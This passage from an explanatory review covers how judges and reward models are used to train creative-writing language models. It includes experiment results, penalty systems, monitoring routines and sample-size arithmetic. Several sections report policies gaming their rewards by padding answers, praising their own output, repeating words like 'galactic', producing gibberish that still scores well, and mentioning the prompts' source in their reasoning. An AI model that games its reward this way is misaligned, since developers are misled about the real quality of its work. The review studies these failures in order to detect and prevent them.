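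The researchers tested the prompted judge and the panel on 2,000 greetings, half of which users had often clicked on and copied. The prompted judge was right 85.5% of the time and the panel 87.6%. The prompted judge's published precision and recall imply that it accepted 98% of the good greetings and about 27% of the bad ones, which gives a J of 0.71, far higher than that of any judge of fiction.

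Company staff and interns then rated the trained models' greetings. The table shows the share they found acceptable.

| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitation of good greetings | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Prompted judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Imitation, then prompted judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |

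Wei and colleagues conclude that the prompted judge is the better reward. The ratings hardly support this, because the percentages imply about 500 greetings per model, so the gap between 95.0% and 94.6% is two greetings. The judge has stronger support from the training runs without the imitation stage, where it worked and the reward model's run did not converge.

Stories are harder to judge. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. A generative reward model trained partly on these comparisons agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a scalar model. The researchers then used the generative model to train a 72-billion-parameter writing model.

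Jia and colleagues also had people compare a writing model trained with their pairwise generative judge with two alternatives. The table shows both sets of human verdicts.

| Writer trained on a generative judge | Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 300 prompts | Same model before reinforcement learning | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| | Model trained on a scalar reward | 67% | 12% | 21% |
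| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| Jia and colleagues, 166 prompts | Same model before reinforcement learning | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| | Model trained on a scalar reward | 17% | 72% | 11% |

In both experiments, people clearly preferred the model's writing after training to its writing before. The storytelling paper calls its raters only "annotators", so they may not have been the screenwriters who supplied the labels.

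### A less accurate judge that trained a better writer

The generative judge that Jia and colleagues used picked the text that people preferred in 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of cultural and creative writing, only slightly better than chance (J = 0.15). Their scalar reward model, trained on far more data, did so in 64.7% of pairs (J = 0.29). Yet the policy trained with the generative judge scored higher on the team's own test, at 3.84, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the scalar model and 1.23 for the untrained model.

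The evidence that training with the less accurate judge worked better is weaker than these scores suggest. The two runs used different training algorithms as well as different rewards. A reward model scored the team's test, though it agreed well with people. The human raters compared a different pair of policies, which had started from a model already trained to write. The policy trained with the generative judge won 28 of those comparisons and lost 18, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five.

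The storytelling experiment by Li and colleagues is a cleaner comparison because it changed only the reward, not the training method. Raters preferred the writer trained on the more accurate judge 62.7% of the time, but the other judge, a scalar reward model, was barely more accurate than chance. The two experiments are compatible if how well a judge works for training depends both on its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs and on how easily a policy can find its mistakes.

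### Padding and self-praise

In the scalar run of the first of those experiments, the policy learned to write longer answers and to end many of them by explaining how well they met the request. In the lighthouse example, it might finish the opening and then add that the imagery captures the keeper's loneliness exactly as the user wished.

| Model | Average length | Of which self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
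| Trained on the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 (22%) |
| Trained on the pairwise generative judge | 1,292 | 58 (4%) |
| Trained only by imitation | 1,251 | 125 (10%) |

Jia and colleagues do not state the unit, which is probably tokens or Chinese characters. The percentages are the same either way.

Some of the scalar run's answers became gibberish, but the model scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark of writing tasks. That was the highest score in the comparison, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have chosen this model.

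Longer answers also break more instructions. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with a writing reward model built from 200,000 human comparisons. With that reward alone, the policy's average answer grew to more than 1,400 tokens. Its WritingBench score rose from 6.14 to 7.05, but its score on a test of complex instructions fell from 74.8% to 68.4%.

Their remedy is to add a second model that checks whether an answer obeys the prompt's explicit rules, such as a word limit. If an answer breaks a rule, the algorithm lowers its score until it falls below the group's average. Suppose three answers score 8, 7 and 4, and the first is over the limit. The smallest penalty that puts it at least one point below the new average is

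penalty = (3 × 8 + 3 × 1 − 19) / (3 − 1) = 4

where 19 is the sum of the scores and the divisor is the number of answers that obeyed the rules. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so training reinforces only the second answer. A policy trained this way scored 7.93 on WritingBench and 79.0% on the complex instructions.

People compared 200 of the new policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the writing reward alone, and preferred the new policy's 45.5% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. Counting those remaining comparisons as half-wins would be correct only if they were all ties.

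*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, found that length is the most common exploit across all kinds of tasks. Simple filters do not stop it. The policy in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) was trained to write very long texts with a penalty for repetition, so it repeated passages in slightly different words. It also opened texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning" and added needless sophisticated-sounding terms, because its reward model gave higher scores to both.

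### Training on the LitBench reward model

The LitBench reward model predicted Reddit votes on human-written stories fairly well, but only weakly predicted readers' choices among machine-written ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used this reward model to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps. At each step, Qwen wrote 16 stories for each of 32 LitBench prompts, about 102,000 stories in all.

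The researchers regularly tested saved copies of the policy on EQ-Bench Creative Writing to see whether the stories were improving. In this benchmark another model, here GLM 5.2, grades 96 stories on 22 criteria. The researchers then repeated the training with a system of penalties called Dynalize.

| Training | Best outside score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Average reward, steps 150–200 |
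|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model and penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policy trained on the reward model alone ended with the higher reward and the lower outside score. Taken at face value, its 1.26-point lead in reward implies that readers would prefer its stories about 78% of the time, but GLM 5.2 rated them almost five points lower.

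By the end of that run, nearly all the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its private reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, also rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model scores only the finished story, so the change in reasoning must have been a side effect of rewarding the stories.

#### How the penalties work

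Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 groups, along with their rewards. It looks for bad habits among the stories that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others. If it finds a habit in at least two groups, it writes a description that a judge can check on a single story. A further check discards descriptions that duplicate an existing penalty. A smaller model then reads every new story and counts the penalties that apply:

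reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Each penalty subtracts half a point, so a story that scores 11.2 and triggers two penalties gets 10.2. A trick that raises the score by more than half a point still produces a net gain after its penalty. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled stories trigger it.

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 different penalties for creative writing. These are some of them, with the training step at which each took effect:

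| Step | Habit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 15 | Stray foreign characters and broken phrases |
| 25 | Stories well over 2,000 words, with added scenes and epilogues |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, such as a sheep whose existence keeps a continent from destruction |
| 55 | Characters who lecture each other on philosophy |
| 95 | A villain who gives in after one short speech |
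| 135 | A twist in which the hero's guilty act turns out to have saved lives |
| 175 | Invented system logs and official documents in the middle of the story |

The system adds at most one penalty at a time, so a habit may have started well before the step shown. Still, a developer would have struggled to write this list in advance. Length is an obvious candidate, but few people would have thought to include sheep that save a continent.

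#### How far to trust the recovery

The outside score fell 4.1 points from its best value without penalties and 1.6 points with them, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not clearly end it. Luck probably explains part of both drops, because the best score is the highest of several noisy measurements. Luck is less likely to explain the 4.8-point difference in the averages over the last 50 steps.

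A bigger concern is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the results. A policy that avoids whatever GLM 5.2 penalises should score well with it, even if readers see no improvement. The researchers recognised this problem in a parallel experiment on counselling replies and had two other models regrade the conversations, which confirmed the result. They did not report the same check for the stories, which no people read.

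Readers might disagree with some of the penalties. Fein and colleagues noticed that the winning Reddit stories often had a twist, so the penalty at step 135 may suppress something voters enjoy. Other penalties, such as the one for garbled text, are hard to dispute.

### Refreshing the judge

A developer could instead retrain the reward model on the exploits. Baldo and colleagues tried this with their counselling model, adding about 15,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained a known exploit. This increased the training set by half, but accuracy on the test set only rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its outside score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new.

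Repeated refreshing worked better in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. A second copy of Qwen3-8B supplied the reward, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. The table shows how much of that gain each method achieved when it used less of the expert's time.

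| How the everyday judge learned from the expert | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| It did not | 8% |
| New written criteria, about 3,000 expert gradings in all | up to 35% |
| Training on 3,000 expert critiques, then 1,500 more every 500 steps | about 80% |
| Training on 20,000 expert critiques, then 10,000 more every 800 steps | 100% |

Each refresh used stories from the current policy, so the judge was trained on new exploits as they spread. When the judge was trained only on the expert's scores, without critiques, and with as much data as in the last row, the policy exploited it within 200 steps of every refresh. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores, which would suit human experts who find it easier to comment on a story than to score it. Rewriting the criteria helped once but hardly at all after that.

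However, the expert was a model that applied one standard throughout. Human experts disagree with each other, so they would probably have to write more critiques. The first 3,000 would cost $60,000 at the $20 per story that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for a detailed assessment.

Instead of training a reward model, some developers have a general-purpose model apply written criteria. Baldo and colleagues cite reports by DeepSeek and the Kimi team as examples, and object that criteria reward only what someone thought to write down. *POLARIS* (2026) uses a frontier model this way for long stories, arguing that a trained reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. Three of its criteria penalize faults, including clichés and predictable plots, found by comparing machine stories with human ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers at Meta train a writing model on criteria they first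 aligned with expert writing.

The wording of such criteria needs testing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two model families through their training. Later versions wrote more predictably but, as judges, did not favour predictable stories more than the base models did. That is good news for anyone who wants to use a newer model as the judge, but when asked which story was more creative, every trained version failed a basic competence check that both base models had passed.

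### What to log and when to stop

These experiments suggest a routine for training a model to write for a judge. Before training, the developer chooses the readers the model should please and has them grade several stories for each prompt. Among stories for the same prompt, the judge's scores should correlate with the readers' scores. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 graded stories to measure this clearly, and used 16 stories for each of 50 prompts.

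During training, the developer has each saved copy of the policy answer the same held-out prompts and logs the following:

| Log | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward, and a score from a judge that plays no part in training | The reward rises while the outside score falls |
| Length, and the share spent on self-explanation | Either grows without the prompts asking for it |
| Obedience to word limits and other explicit rules | It drops below the starting model's level |
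| Words, openings and endings that recur across prompts | One of them spreads, as "galactic" did |
| The policy's reasoning | It mentions the judge, the benchmark or the source of the prompts |
| Groups in which every story gets the same score | Their share grows |

Somebody should also read roughly 20 stories in one sitting at every check. An outside judge can give bad writing high scores, as WritingBench did with gibberish. Comparisons of single stories can also miss a collapse, since one story about a galactic empire may be good and the repetition shows only when someone reads many stories together.

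Ye and Benton checked their policy every 50 steps with 100 expert gradings, and refreshed the judge if the average grade had fallen by at least one standard deviation. They found the damage difficult to undo once a policy had learned an exploit. It is therefore safer to save a copy of the policy at every check, return to the best copy when the writing gets worse, refresh the judge on new stories from that copy, and continue training from there.

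### How many human comparisons to buy

Suppose the developer uses pairwise comparisons to find out whether readers prefer the current policy to an earlier copy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% rather than 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

comparisons. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The number falls quickly for larger differences:

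| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

If readers call a fifth of the pairs ties, the developer needs about 975 pairs to get 780 clear verdicts. Each pair should have its own prompt and its own reader. Three verdicts on each of 260 pairs would give the developer less information, because readers of the same pair tend to agree.

Comparing the two copies directly also saves money. If readers instead compared each copy with a third model, they would need about 1,560 comparisons per copy to detect a rise in win rate from 50% to 55%, which is four times as many in total as comparing the copies directly.

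A check with 100 comparisons would detect a five-point change only about one time in six. Checks this small can catch a collapse, but they also raise false alarms. With ten independent checks at the usual 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A bad result should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone discards a week of training. The published human tests were also too small to detect a five-point change reliably. The storytelling experiment, with 300 prompts, could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

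The number of verdicts needed also depends on who the readers are. In the experiment on passages in the style of famous authors, two trained writers agreed on about 77% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%. Under the consensus model, a lead of 55% in the writers' votes would be only about 52% in the general readers' votes. Detecting it would take roughly 4,200 verdicts from general readers, compared with 780 from writers. This assumes that both groups have the same favourites. They often don't, so a developer who is writing for general readers can't save money by asking writers instead.

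Reading two 1,000-word stories takes about eight minutes, so 780 comparisons would cost about $4,200 at the $40 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts.
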